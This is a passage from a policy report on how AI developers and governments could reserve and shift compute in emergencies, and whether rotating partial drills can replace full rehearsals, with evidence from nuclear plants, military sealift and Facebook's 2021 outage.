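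Elastic training would help more. An elastic job continues on fewer machines when it loses some and expands again when they return. In 2025 developers of PyTorch, a widely used set of AI programming tools, trained a language model on 300 chips while deliberately causing about 2,000 failures, without restarting from a checkpoint. If a company's main training run could shrink by half and continue, handing over machines would slow the project instead of stopping it, and managers would probably agree sooner. However, the test used about 1% as many chips as the surge in the example above, and it removed a few machines at a time, not half of them within ten minutes.

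A reasonable test programme would borrow from Facebook. The developer could run small drains every week on randomly chosen clusters, recording each term of the two formulas separately. Once or twice a year, it could take over a large cluster for a few hours, preferably just before planned maintenance, when the jobs have to stop anyway. The large test would show whether storage, the scheduler and the decision-making work at that scale, and the weekly drains would show whether the results still hold after software changes.

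### Public computing reserves

Governments have also tried to arrange surge compute, and their delays come mostly from legal agreements. In March 2020 the US government, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers free time on supercomputers. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), the consortium had a working process for allocating machines within a week. It eventually had 43 members and more than 600 petaflops of computing power (600 million billion calculations a second). It reviewed over 180 proposals and supported more than 100 projects, on subjects from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies.

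The consortium was fast because it used the National Science Foundation's existing system for reviewing proposals and everyone wanted to help. Its members had no formal agreements with each other, so it could support only open, publishable research. This ruled out much of the private work on treatments. Other scientific projects had to wait while their machines and support staff were busy with the pandemic.

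In its October 2021 blueprint, the council proposed a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve. It compared the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, a group of commercial aircraft that the US military can call on in a crisis. A programme office would sign agreements with the owners of computers, define what triggers activation and run the reserve. This would cost about $4 million a year, including the software to link the machines.

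The machines themselves would cost much more. The council estimated that agencies would need 20% more capacity than they normally use. Government computing centres could run ordinary work on the extra machines, but they would have to hand over a much larger share of their systems during an emergency. Most of the surge capacity would therefore still come from interrupting other users' computing jobs.

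The council wanted at least one exercise a year to test the software, the machines and the working relationships between computing staff and crisis experts such as hurricane modellers. Supporters of the idea who spoke at a panel that Route Fifty (2021) covered had also called for well-resourced drills, and for agreements on data and intellectual property before a crisis.

The National Strategic Computing Reserve still didn't exist as a working organisation in August 2024, when 20 experts, mostly from government, met in Washington for a tabletop exercise about it. *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024) describes two scenarios, a huge leak of liquefied natural gas in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. Participants listed the computers, data and experts they could offer, who might use them and what legal powers they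 would need.

The participants expected that technical problems between agencies could be solved fairly quickly with enough effort. Getting the authority to share resources was harder. It can take months even in a crisis, and may require a new law or a presidential order. If the decision takes three months, cutting the time to load the models from 45 minutes to 45 seconds hardly matters. The participants also couldn't say how large a disaster should be to activate the reserve, or whether the reserve should support urgent operations, such as planning evacuation routes, as well as research.

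Cohen and Patel recommended regular follow-up exercises that use detailed scenarios and are closer to functional exercises. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists a pilot office for the reserve and only two activities, the tabletop exercise and a workshop in March 2025. *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025) describes the workshop as a meeting about computational methods for making decisions in emergencies. There is no public record of anyone moving a real job onto the reserve's machines in a drill, so it is unknown how long the reserve would take to provide capacity.

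The reserve would also face a hardware mismatch that was less serious in 2020. Simulations of weather or explosions need double-precision arithmetic, which limits rounding errors, but AI work benefits much less from it. Reuters' *As chip industry chases AI, US national labs look to newcomers* (2026) reports that the double-precision performance of Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin chips has declined by some measures. A government that counted all the AI chips in the country as a reserve for natural disasters would overestimate how many were suitable. The same chips would be well suited to investigating an AI model, though an old supercomputer might not be.

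### Moving compute to safety work

A developer might need to move compute after a data centre fails or a government asks for help. It might also want to stop some research and use the chips for safety work if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team that was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date to the effort over the next four years. It gave no schedule for delivering the chips. The promise covered only compute secured by then, so if OpenAI's fleet later grew fivefold, the same number of chips would be 4% of the total.

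The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

This was a standing budget, not a surge, so we can't infer from it how OpenAI would behave in an emergency. Its leaders might well move chips faster after a frightening incident than they did for long-term research. But the people who refused the team's requests had products to run on those chips, and they would still have those products to run in an emergency. If the promise had specified a number of chips and a date, the team could at least have shown early on that it was not being kept.

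Newer proposals would move compute only if a specified event occurred. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do a growing part of the research that improves them. IFP, a Washington think tank, responded with a plan for how pacing could work. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff out of that research.

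Under IFP's plan, the freed chips could go to spreading the benefits of existing AI, by serving more customers and developing new applications. They could also go to research that would make further automation safer or help society withstand its effects, for example through better cybersecurity. IFP argues that this need not slow innovation overall. It also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, formerly of Google DeepMind, have publicly suggested they would support managing the pace of development. Such support does not mean that a list of the jobs to stop exists.

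Serving more customers is ordinary work, and a developer with good software could do it within hours if the chips are suitable. Safety research is harder to expand quickly because it needs experiments that are ready to run. If a safety team normally has 1,000 chips and suddenly receives 20,000, most of them may sit idle for weeks while the researchers decide what to try. AI agents could propose and run experiments in the meantime, but the company might have crossed the threshold because it no longer trusted its agents to do research unsupervised.

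Someone also has to check that the old work has stopped. Much of the computing in safety research looks like that in other AI research, and a better training method can serve both purposes. A company could therefore relabel its projects and report that it had moved 20,000 chips without changing what most of them did. An outside observer would need to see the jobs before and after the move, with access arranged in advance.

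No developer has published an account of rehearsing such a move. In 2024 Anthropic promised to write a procedure for pausing a training run and to practise for such scenarios, but this would cover only stopping the work, not reassigning the chips. In a small first rehearsal, a company could pick a few clusters doing automated research, stop the jobs, give the chips to its safety team for two days, and record how long it took until half the chips were running an experiment the team had chosen. The team would need a list of experiments beforehand, and if it couldn't write one, the company would have found the main obstacle before stopping any jobs.

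## The argument that rotating partial drills can replace full rehearsal

Lending a few clusters to a safety team for two days is a partial drill. A developer could hold a drill of about that size every few months, each time on different functions, and practise its whole response plan within a year without ever tying up every team at once. A schedule like this, which covers every function over a set period, consists of rotating partial drills. A manager who has to pay for exercises might conclude that it makes a full rehearsal unnecessary. The argument has four premises:

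1. A plan divides into functions that staff can test separately.
2. If each function works, the whole plan works.
3. A rotation reaches each function before people's skills fade and equipment changes.
4. Partial drills cost less and disrupt less than a full rehearsal, so the organisation will actually hold them.

All four are at least partly true, but the second is the weakest.

### Dividing the plan

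A developer could draw eight functions from the October guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA: detecting the problem, escalating it, shutting down the agents, preserving evidence, revoking passwords and keys, checking controls before a restart, warning victims and notifying governments. Staff can drill most of these separately. To test detection, for example, someone could trip a canary, a decoy that no agent has a reason to touch, and time how long the alert takes to reach the duty staff.

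But two functions can look separate in the plan and interfere with each other in practice. The agencies recommend running agents, where possible, on single-use infrastructure, which staff set up for one job and then discard. According to the National Law Review, they also want developers to preserve the environments involved in an incident. If the shutdown command discards an agent's environment along with the agent, the shutdown and evidence teams could still both pass separate drills, because the evidence team's drill starts with an environment that is still running. In a real incident, the shutdown team would go first and discard the environment that the evidence team needs to preserve.

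The developer can fix this by drilling shutdown and evidence together as one function. That works for any overlap it knows about, but the drills get bigger each time it combines functions. If it kept combining them until no two functions shared anything, it might end up with a single function, and drilling that would be a full rehearsal.

### From working parts to a working whole

Large failures often start in small parts. *Weathering the Unexpected* gives the example of a company that loses a data centre and has to move its services elsewhere in a certain order. If one core service, such as the one that looks up network addresses, fails to switch to its backup, the whole recovery can stall. Fixing the parts also makes the whole plan more reliable. If a plan needs all of its eight functions to work, and they fail independently, raising each function's chance of working from 90% to 99% raises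 the plan's chance from 43% to 92%.

Multiplying the chances like this assumes that functions that work alone also work together. In the imaginary overnight withdrawal, the rollback and records teams each passed their own drill and then both needed Maria at the same time. Handovers between functions can also cause delays. A drill on notifying a government usually begins when someone gives the lawyers a clear account of what happened, but in a real incident that account may take weeks to reach them. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar. A drill that timed only the writing of the notice would probably have missed nearly all of that delay.

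Eight functions form 28 pairs and 56 groups of three, and any of these combinations could have a hidden problem. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the software failures examined, and that progressively fewer involved three or more, up to about six. A function in a response plan isn't much like an input to a program, so the proportions may not carry over. If the general pattern holds, drills of single functions will find many of the faults and drills of pairs will find more, but a few will appear only when several functions run at once.

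Supporters of rotation can fairly argue that it tests shared dependencies more often, such as the company login or the system that pages duty staff. Every partial drill uses these, so four drills a year check them four times, while an annual rehearsal checks them once. Organisers can also leave key people out of a drill, as Google does with critical staff, experts and leaders in some of its tests. A records drill without Maria would have shown how much the team relied on her. But neither repeating partial drills nor leaving people out shows what happens when everyone needs the same thing at once. For example, Google's conference line for 40 callers would have worked in a drill with six people.

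### Practising before skills fade

If a rotation covers every function once a year, no function goes more than 12 months without practice, but individual staff may go much longer. Suppose six engineers share the overnight duty for rollbacks and two of them take part in each annual drill. Even if they take turns, each practises only once every three years, and some will leave the company before their turn comes. The company would still record its rollback drill as completed on time.

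A yearly full rehearsal has the same weakness, and repeating it for every shift would be far too expensive. A partial drill is small enough to repeat. Three short rollback drills in one week would cover all six engineers, and new staff could do one before they join the duty roster. Some functions also need drills more often than others. A list of emergency phone numbers may need checking every month, while a team that restores backups as part of its normal work may hardly need drills.

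Equipment often stops working suddenly. In the overnight example, the rollback tool broke the day someone moved the earlier model's files, and it would have stayed broken until the next drill, whether that was a week or 11 months away. A change to a tool, supplier or team should therefore trigger a drill of the functions that depend on it, even if none is scheduled until next spring.

### Cost and drills that become a formality

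Even organisations that deal with emergencies every day struggle to arrange full exercises. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Enhancing Operational Readiness* (2026), the fire department of North Port, Florida, says logistics usually limit its large-scale casualty training to tabletop exercises or policy reviews. DomPrep, a publication about emergency preparedness, describes hospitals that lack the money and time for full-scale exercises and practise parts of their plans instead. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson describing exercises in which teams "discuss and work through" scenarios, which sounds like a tabletop. Without rotating partial drills, many organisations would realistically run no live exercises.

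But a drill that is easy to hold can easily become a routine that teaches the company nothing. After two years, the quarterly rollback drill may involve the same two engineers, in the same region, at the same quiet hour, following last year's script and passing every time. Google's early company-wide tests were safe and undisruptive, and the organisers knew that some were of little use, but the tests got teams to take part. In later years, the organisers tolerated fewer weak tests.

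Partial drills can become a formality, and the remedy is to make them harder over time. Someone outside the team could change one condition before each drill, such as the shift, the region or the availability of the most experienced engineer. If four drills in a row find no fault, they are probably too easy. Full rehearsals can become a formality too, and managers have even more reason to script them because every department is watching.

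### A model with eight functions

Suppose a plan has eight functions. One company rehearses all eight together one night a year. Another drills two each quarter, always in the same pairs. Both schedules drill each function once a year, but the full rehearsal exercises all 28 pairs of functions and the rotation exercises only four.

Suppose also that a function is certain to work just after its drill, and that its chance of working then halves every 12 months. The functions fail independently, and the response succeeds only if all eight work. The chance that one function works t months after its drill is:

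Chance of working = 0.5^(t/12)

Multiplying eight of these chances together adds up the months in the exponents:

Readiness = 0.5^(T/12), where T is the sum of the months since each function's last drill

With one full rehearsal a year, T starts at 0 and reaches 8 × 12 = 96 just before the next rehearsal. Readiness therefore falls from 100% to 0.5^8, or 0.4%.

Once the rotation has run for a year, the four pairs are 0, 3, 6 and 9 months past their last drill each time a drill ends. Each pair contains two functions, so T is 36 and readiness is 0.5^3, or 12.5%. Three months later, T is 60 and readiness is 0.5^5, or 3.1%. The next drill brings it back to 12.5%.

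When something shrinks by a constant percentage each month, its average over a period is:

Average = (start − end) / (0.693 × number of halvings)

The full rehearsal has eight halvings in a year, so its average is (1 − 0.004) / (0.693 × 8), or 18%, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The rotation has two halvings in each quarter, so its average is (0.125 − 0.031) / (0.693 × 2), or 7%.

If each function's half-life is five years, the 12 in the formulas becomes 60. Readiness then falls from 100% to 33% (1.6 halvings) in the year after a full rehearsal. Under the rotation, it moves between 66% and 50%, falling by 0.4 halvings each quarter.

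| | Full rehearsal once a year | Two functions each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs exercised together | 28 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| Average readiness, 12-month half-life | 18% | 7% |
| Lowest readiness, 12-month half-life | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| Average readiness, five-year half-life | 60% | 58% |
| Lowest readiness, five-year half-life | 33% | 50% |

The full rehearsal has the better average, but its low is worse than the rotation's because the low depends on the largest value of T. T averages 48 months under both schedules, but it ranges from 0 to 96 under the full rehearsal and only from 36 to 60 under the rotation.

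The average depends on the shape of the curve. With a 12-month half-life, the company that holds a full rehearsal averages 54% readiness in the first quarter afterwards, 47 percentage points better than the rotation. In the last quarter it averages below 1%, but that is only 6 points worse than the rotation, because readiness can't fall below zero. The early gain therefore outweighs the late loss. With a five-year half-life, the curve is nearly straight, so the gains and losses almost cancel and the two averages are close.

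The average is the right figure to compare if emergencies come at random, but the low point matters more if someone else can choose the moment, as a thief who has learned the rehearsal date could.

With a 12-month half-life, both companies would fail most of the time, and drilling more often would help them far more than switching schedules. If partial drills can be held every month, each function gets one every four months, and readiness averages 40% with a low of 31%. If full rehearsals slip to every second year, the average readiness of the company that relies on them drops from 18% to 9%. With the five-year half-life, the same slip reduces it from 60% to 40%, well below the rotation's 58%. This is the best argument for the fourth premise.

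### What the assumptions leave out

The model's biggest omission is problems between functions. Suppose each of the 28 pairs has a 2% chance of a hidden clash like the one over Maria, and any clash ruins the response. Suppose also that exercising a pair always exposes its clash and staff then correct it. The full rehearsal tests all 28 pairs, but the rotation leaves 24 untested, and the chance that none of them has a clash is 0.98^24, or 62%. With a five-year half-life, the rotation's average then falls from 58% to 35% and its low from 50% to 31%, so the full rehearsal is better on both. These assumptions favor the full rehearsal, since one night with one scenario won't expose every clash and new ones will develop during the year.

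The model also assumes that all eight functions are essential, but a response can succeed without some of them. If a company notifies a government late, it may be fined, but the AI system is still offline. Sometimes either of two functions is enough, for example when a company has two independent ways to stop an agent.

Engineers have studied rotation mostly for backup equipment of this kind. *IEC 61508* (Contini, Copelli and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of testing redundant safety equipment that needs only one working part. Staff could test all the parts one right after another or spread the tests evenly over the interval. Spreading them reduced the average chance of total failure by about 37% with two parts and 68% with three, because at least one part had always been tested recently. With two parts, it also roughly halved the peak chance. *Optimal staggered testing strategies for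 heterogeneously redundant safety systems* (Liu, 2014) found that even spacing is still best for two parts when one fails more often than the other.

So a developer should alternate its tests of two shutdown methods, and probably its drills for the incident commander and the deputy. However, the benefit depends on thorough tests. The benefit Contini and colleagues found for two parts fell to 16% when a test could detect only 90% of faults, and to under 2% when it could detect only 50%. A shutdown drill that skips the real login also can't detect every fault. The 61508 Association's *Staggered Proof Testing Coefficients* (2024), written for safety engineers, describes the benefits for highly redundant systems as considerable "on paper".

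The assumption that functions fail independently is also doubtful. If half the security team resigns, several functions get worse together. When functions tend to fail at the same time, the chance that all eight work is higher than the model predicts, because the failures are concentrated in the same months. A drill also doesn't necessarily restore a function to 100%, particularly if nobody corrects what went wrong. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing schedules, but no developer should report one of them as its readiness.

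### Mixed schedules

A company can keep most of the rotation's advantages while testing many more of the connections between functions. Changing the pairs every year would be a slow way to do this, because covering all 28 pairs would take at least seven years. Some functions would also have to wait more than 12 months between drills whenever the pairs changed.

It's better to pair functions by what they share. Staff could draw a grid of the eight functions and list in each cell the people, tools, accounts and suppliers that the two functions share. Much of this information would come from the records of agents, infrastructure and outside suppliers that participants in the NIST workshop wanted, according to ExecutiveGov. Shutdown and evidence would be among the pairs that share the most, while detection and the letter to the government might share only the login.

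A grid based on documents would have missed Maria, but evaluators in the two partial drills could have listed everyone the teams called and every system they opened, with almost no extra work. Her name would have appeared on both lists, and the company would have known which two functions to drill together.

Linking the drills tests the handovers between functions. If the eight functions run in order, there are seven handovers. Drilling neighbouring functions in pairs covers four of them. The other three fall between one quarter's drill and the next, and the company can cover them by starting each drill with the real output of the last one. The shutdown team would get the alert that the escalation team wrote in March, with the time zone missing and the wrong server name, instead of a clean one from the organisers. A linked series can show whether the information is good enough, but not whether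 it would arrive in time.

That leaves overload and delays, which mostly need a full rehearsal to test. Suppose the company holds one each year and drills a different pair of functions three, six and nine months later. With a 12-month half-life, the model gives an average readiness of 22% and a low of 3.1%. With a five-year half-life, it gives 69% and 50%. These figures match or beat those of both original schedules, but the company now runs 14 function drills a year instead of eight. If it used all 14 in a rotation of seven evenly spaced two-function drills, the average would be 21% and the low 14% with the 12-month half-life. Keeping skills fresh is therefore a poor reason to add a full rehearsal, which is useful because it exercises the 24 pairs of functions that the rotation never drills together.

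Airports already have to combine partial drills with full-scale exercises. *Annex 14*, the airport standards of the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, lets an airport hold a full-scale exercise at least every two years, with partial exercises in the year between to check that it has corrected the faults. Alternatively, the airport can hold a series of modular tests, starting in the first year and ending with a full-scale exercise within three years. The UK CAA's *Aerodrome Emergency Planning* (2026) shortened Britain's cycle from four years to three. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Aviation Regulations* (2022) require a full-scale exercise every two years at designated international airports and every four years at others, and fire, police and medical services must all take part.

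None of these rules lets the modules replace the full exercise. The rules reflect regulators' judgment and don't prove that the schedule works, and airports depend more than AI developers do on outside services arriving at one place. But the regulators knew how much a full exercise costs and still required one.

A mixed schedule can also include drills without notice. It makes sense to start with small ones, because a misunderstanding does less damage among four people than among 400. Google's teams had practised on smaller failures for years before a company-wide exercise took down several data-centre clusters and offices without notice. Staff resolved most of the scenarios painlessly.

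### When each schedule is the better choice

Rotation alone suits a company whose functions share few people and tools, particularly if those tools change often. It is also the better choice when a full rehearsal would endanger a service that customers depend on, or when managers would keep postponing the rehearsal and so never find the clashes it is meant to reveal.

A yearly full rehearsal without a rotation makes most sense for a small developer. If the same five people handle detection, shutdown and calls to customers, every partial drill takes up most of the team, so a rotation saves little. The main danger is that the five will have too much to do at once, and only a full rehearsal would show that.

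A full rehearsal is also worth holding when a company knows in advance when a danger will arise. OpenAI, for example, knew when it would begin testing its models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards off. Such a developer could rehearse the whole plan the week before and start the test while its readiness was near its peak. A full rehearsal is also useful after a company rewrites its plan or moves to a new cloud supplier, since its old drills provide little evidence of how well the new arrangements work together.

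Most large developers would do better to run partial drills at least once a quarter, pairing functions by what they share, and a full rehearsal every year or two. They should begin with the partial drills. If each of eight functions has only a 70% chance of working, all eight will work together about 6% of the time. A full rehearsal would then keep every team up all night to find faults that a few people could have found in an afternoon.

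## Evidence from other fields on partial drills and full rehearsals

No published study appears to have assigned some organisations to rotating partial drills and others to full rehearsals, then compared how they coped with real emergencies. Serious emergencies are rare, so a researcher would need to follow many organisations or wait a very long time, and few managers would let an outsider choose their exercise schedule at random.

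In a 1963 laboratory experiment, the psychologists James Naylor and George Briggs had people learn a complicated task either whole or in parts. Learning it whole worked better when the parts depended closely on one another, while learning the parts separately worked better when they were largely independent. The experiment tested individual learners, so the result may not carry over to a company with eight response teams, but it fits the view that rotation suits a plan whose functions have little in common.

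Other fields have rehearsed for emergencies for decades. Their experience is indirect evidence about the assumptions behind rotation, particularly that a plan will work if each of its functions works, and that staff will practise again before their skills fade.

### Nuclear power plants

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required every nuclear plant to hold a yearly exercise of its emergency plans for the site and the surrounding area. According to NRC (2005), state and local governments have had to take part only every second year since 1984, and the same has applied to plants' exercises of their own plans since 1996.

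The second change began with a petition from a utility, the Virginia Electric Power Company. The company wanted to hold an integrated exercise, which tests the parts of the plan together, every two years instead of every year (NRC, 1995). In return, each plant would do whatever was necessary to stay capable between exercises. The commission agreed, and NRC's *Production and Utilization Facilities; Emergency Planning and Preparedness Exercise Requirements* (1996) gave plants more freedom in how they train during the two years.

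The utility had good reason to want cheaper exercises, but it did not ask to drop the integrated one. A manager at an AI developer might propose much the same change, with half as many full rehearsals and more small drills.

Appendix E to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations currently requires a plant to hold drills between its two-yearly exercises. At least one of these drills must combine several of the main functions, such as judging how serious an accident is, notifying the authorities and repairing equipment. The plant needn't open all its emergency centres for these drills. Instructors may coach the staff, and staff may solve problems without a controller stepping in. If the two-yearly exercise goes badly enough, the NRC can order another.

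The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, distinguishes full from partial participation by state and local governments. In full participation, enough emergency workers must take part to verify that they could do what the scenario demands, and the exercise must test everyone's combined ability to assess and respond to an accident. In partial participation, officials practise only deciding how to protect the public and communicating with the plant and one another. A state with several plants must participate fully in one exercise every two years and can participate partially in the others.

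The regulator saves effort in the same way. According to NRC's *Exercise Schedules*, its headquarters and regional staff typically join four full-scale exercises a year, chosen from a longer list. An exercise can therefore be a full rehearsal for the plant even if outside organisations take a smaller part. AI developers and governments could copy this fairly easily. For example, an agency could send a whole team to one developer's rehearsal each year and join the others only by phone.

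Appendix E also requires a plant's exercises to cover five elements over each eight-year cycle. They must include an attack on the site, an accident that releases little or no radiation, and an emergency that starts at a severe level or quickly reaches one. They must also include the emergency measures for a fire or explosion that disables a large part of the plant, and cooperation with outside help. A plant holds only four of these exercises per cycle, so at least one must cover more than one element.

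It makes sense to include the accident with little or no release, because if every exercise ends in an evacuation, staff may learn to recommend one regardless of the instrument readings. An AI developer's exercises could have the same flaw if every alert turned out to be an escaped agent. Its staff should sometimes face an alarming report that doesn't justify withdrawing the model, so that they practice deciding to leave it running.

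During the pandemic, the NRC let some plants postpone exercises due in 2020 and 2021. A researcher could test the two-year interval by comparing the next graded results of plants that went longer on drills alone with those of plants that kept to the schedule. The comparison would be rough, since the outbreaks that delayed an exercise probably also disrupted staffing and training. Without such a comparison, the postponements are not evidence for or against longer gaps.

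The nuclear rules support the idea that staff can practise functions separately. The NRC trusted drills enough to halve the number of integrated exercises, but not to abolish them. That was a regulator's judgment about whether a response will work as a whole if each part works in drills, and the rules alone don't show that the judgment is right. The NRC also publishes exercise dates in advance, so a good result mostly shows what a plant can do when it has had time to prepare.

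A reactor also changes far more slowly than an AI system. Its pumps and control room may stay much the same for decades, while an AI developer may replace its main model several times in two years. By the end of an eight-year cycle, a developer would be rehearsing for systems that didn't exist when the cycle began. It could still use a required list of scenarios, but work through it in a year or two.

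### Ships that have to be ready in five days

The US government keeps several dozen cargo ships mostly idle in port, each with a small crew, in case it has to move an army overseas. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (2025) explains that these ships and the commercial fleet together carry about 90% of the combat equipment that Army and Marine units take with them. Most of the reserve ships are supposed to be ready to sail five days after the order. Compute surge capacity is the same kind of promise. The ships are useful only if they have full crews, working engines and safety certificates in time.

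gCaptain's *U.S. Transportation Command turbo activation* describes a real activation in which two ships that should have been ready in five days, the Cape Lambert and the Cape Diamond, took 60 and 131 days. In response, US Transportation Command, which runs military transport, started exercises called Turbo Activation with the Maritime Administration, the civilian agency that looks after most of the ships. The exercises have run since 1994, according to DVIDS, a US military news service. Crews get no notice, and an exercise typically involves only a few ships.

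This looks like a rotation, but an uneven one. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* found that some ships had been activated several times and others rarely or never, and that the number of exercises varied from year to year. Even a strict rotation would have been slow. With four exercises a year and four ships in each (invented but plausible numbers), it would take almost four years to reach 61 ships.

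Between tests, commanders relied on readiness reports, which were often wrong. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Surge Sealift Readiness Reporting* (2020) checked the reports for the 15 ships under the Navy's Military Sealift Command in fiscal years 2017 and 2018 and found inaccuracies for all 15. Inspectors had found 32 faults serious enough to require the most severe kind of report, but the contractors running the ships had filed only four of those reports. One ship, the USNS Benavidez, was listed as available for 43 days after an inspection found major faults.

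The Maritime Administration's contractors used different definitions, so one of its ships counted as available for 99 days with a fault that would have disqualified it under the Navy's criteria. Transportation Command disputed part of the audit, arguing that the auditors had misunderstood the ships' complex engineering and overstated the seriousness of some major faults. But it accepted some of the discrepancies and didn't supply documents to explain all of the others.

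In September 2019 the command ran a much larger test, Turbo Activation 19-Plus. It ordered 33 of the 61 ships to activate at once, which Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019) calls the largest such test in the command's history. Thirty-two put to sea, but many of them had mechanical or operational problems. The maritime historian Mercogliano (2021), in *Turbo Activation*, gives the official result as a "cumulative fleet success rate" of 40.7%. The goal was for 85% of the fleet to be ready.

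The low figure combines two shortfalls. When the order came, the command counted 39 of the 61 ships as ready, and 21 of the 33 ships it activated then performed well enough to count as successes:

39/61 × 21/33 = 0.639 × 0.636 = 40.7%

The command already knew about the first shortfall and could have calculated it without starting an engine. The exercise revealed the second. More than a third of the ships the command called on didn't perform as it needed, even though all but one of them sailed. An AI developer could miss the same sort of problem if its surge test only counted how many servers had started.

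This case supports a proper rotation of small exercises at least as much as it supports a big one. A worn engine can also be found when a ship activates alone. The command could have found much of the trouble years earlier if every ship had taken its turn in the small exercises and someone had checked the readiness reports against the inspections.

The large scale did test something small exercises couldn't, which was whether all the ships could find crews at once. They draw their extra crew from the same limited supply of civilian sailors, mostly through union hiring halls. A hall that can easily find sailors for three ships may not find enough for 33, which is the same problem as two teams both calling Maria, but with a few hundred people instead of one. In an account published by DVIDS, Captain Hans Lynch, who was in charge on the East Coast, says the biggest difference from earlier exercises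 was the number of ships, and he considers it a really good test of whether the halls could crew them all simultaneously.

Mercogliano doubts that the exercise properly tested even this. The jobs were advertised for a short, fixed period, so sailors could take them between regular postings or move over from other ships for a few days. In a war lasting more than six months, the country would need crews for both the reserve ships and the ships those sailors had left. The exercise also loaded no cargo, although carrying cargo is the ships' purpose. Some ships practised sailing in convoy, but the Navy had too few escorts to protect them. The exercise was the largest in the fleet's history, but it called on about half of the ships and lasted less than two weeks.

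Later exercises filled some of these gaps. In August 2021 the command scheduled 18 of the fleet's 54 ships for activation. Quarantine rules stretched the activation beyond the normal five days, a hurricane kept two ships in port, and a third ship stayed behind for reasons Mercogliano couldn't establish. The other 15 sailed, again without cargo. The organisers never activated all the ships of one type, so every ship that sailed had a sister ship in port that could lend it parts or crew. Ships wouldn't have that backup in a full mobilisation.

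In 2026 an exercise called Turbo Fusion linked the ships to the rest of the supply chain. The Defense Logistics Agency reports that the exercise began with the activation of a newly acquired ship, the Cape Starr, and that trains, freight and ships moved at the same time on both coasts. Organisers tracked cargo as it passed from one kind of transport to another. Turbo Fusion involved fewer ships than the 2019 exercise but tested more of these handovers, which is probably the better use of money once the condition of the ships is known.

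Finding a weakness didn't mean anyone could fix it quickly. In 2018, before the big exercise, the Navy had planned to extend the lives of 31 old ships, buy about 26 used ones and build new ones. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Navy had extended the lives of six, bought seven and started building none. Officials said that life extensions were increasingly expensive and usually didn't make a ship more ready. Congress had also limited purchases of foreign-built ships to ten.

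The 2019 score is now mostly out of date because the fleet has changed so much. General Randall Reed, who heads Transportation Command, told the Senate that 14 ships were retiring during the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, with 11 more to follow between 2027 and 2031 (Reed (2026), in *Statement of General Randall Reed*). Ships that the Army had used to store equipment at sea have temporarily replaced some of the lost capacity. An AI developer's fleet of chips can change as much in a single year, so the results of a surge test go out of date even sooner there.

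In other respects, AI developers can check their surge capacity more easily than the sealift fleet can. A reserve ship may sit idle for years with unnoticed faults, but most of a developer's surge compute runs other jobs every day, so a broken chip is soon noticed. A developer can also test a cluster for an hour at a time, whereas activating a ship takes days. Staffing is the harder problem, because developers, like the sealift fleet, depend on a small number of specialists who already have other work.

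### Facebook on October 4, 2021

Facebook ran frequent drain tests, as well as storm drills in which it cut off whole data centres or regions. It still lost all its services for about six hours on October 4, 2021, as Richard (2022) recounted in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

Facebook published its account the day after the outage (Facebook, 2021). During routine maintenance, someone ran a command to assess the capacity of the backbone, the private network that joins all of Facebook's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. An auditing program should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so.

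Facebook also had smaller sites that told the rest of the internet where to find its servers. If one of these sites lost contact with the data centres, a safety rule made it stop advertising its own address, on the assumption that its connection was faulty. This rule works well when one site has a problem, because other sites can take over its work. When the backbone failed, every site applied the rule at the same moment, and Facebook became unreachable even though the servers that gave out its addresses were still running. A drill that cut off a single site would not have revealed this problem, because the rule would have worked as intended.

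The engineers then found that they couldn't reach the data centres remotely, because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages had also stopped working. The company had to send people to the buildings, which it had deliberately made hard to enter, and the equipment inside was hard to modify even in person.

The drills helped with the last stage. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and turning everything back on at once could have overloaded the electrical systems and caches. Engineers had brought regions back gradually in many storm drills, and they did the same for the whole company. Services returned fairly quickly without another general failure.

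Facebook was judging its own drills one day after an embarrassing failure, and nobody can know how the restart would have gone without them. Its claim is still believable, because the engineers did almost the same things in the emergency as in the drills. Practice on one region therefore carried over to recovering from the loss of the whole backbone, which Facebook had never simulated, and this favours partial drills. But the recovery couldn't start until someone had restored the network that everything else relied on, which is strong evidence against assuming that a system will work as a whole because each part works in a drill.

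A full rehearsal might not have found the problem either. Storm drills were already very large live exercises, and their organisers had never chosen this failure. Switching off the entire backbone on purpose would have been reckless. A much smaller drill might have found the problem. Four engineers could have tried to reach the routers in one data centre without using the company network, and timed how long it took to get someone inside. Someone could also have sent the auditing program a dangerous command on a test network to see whether it was blocked.

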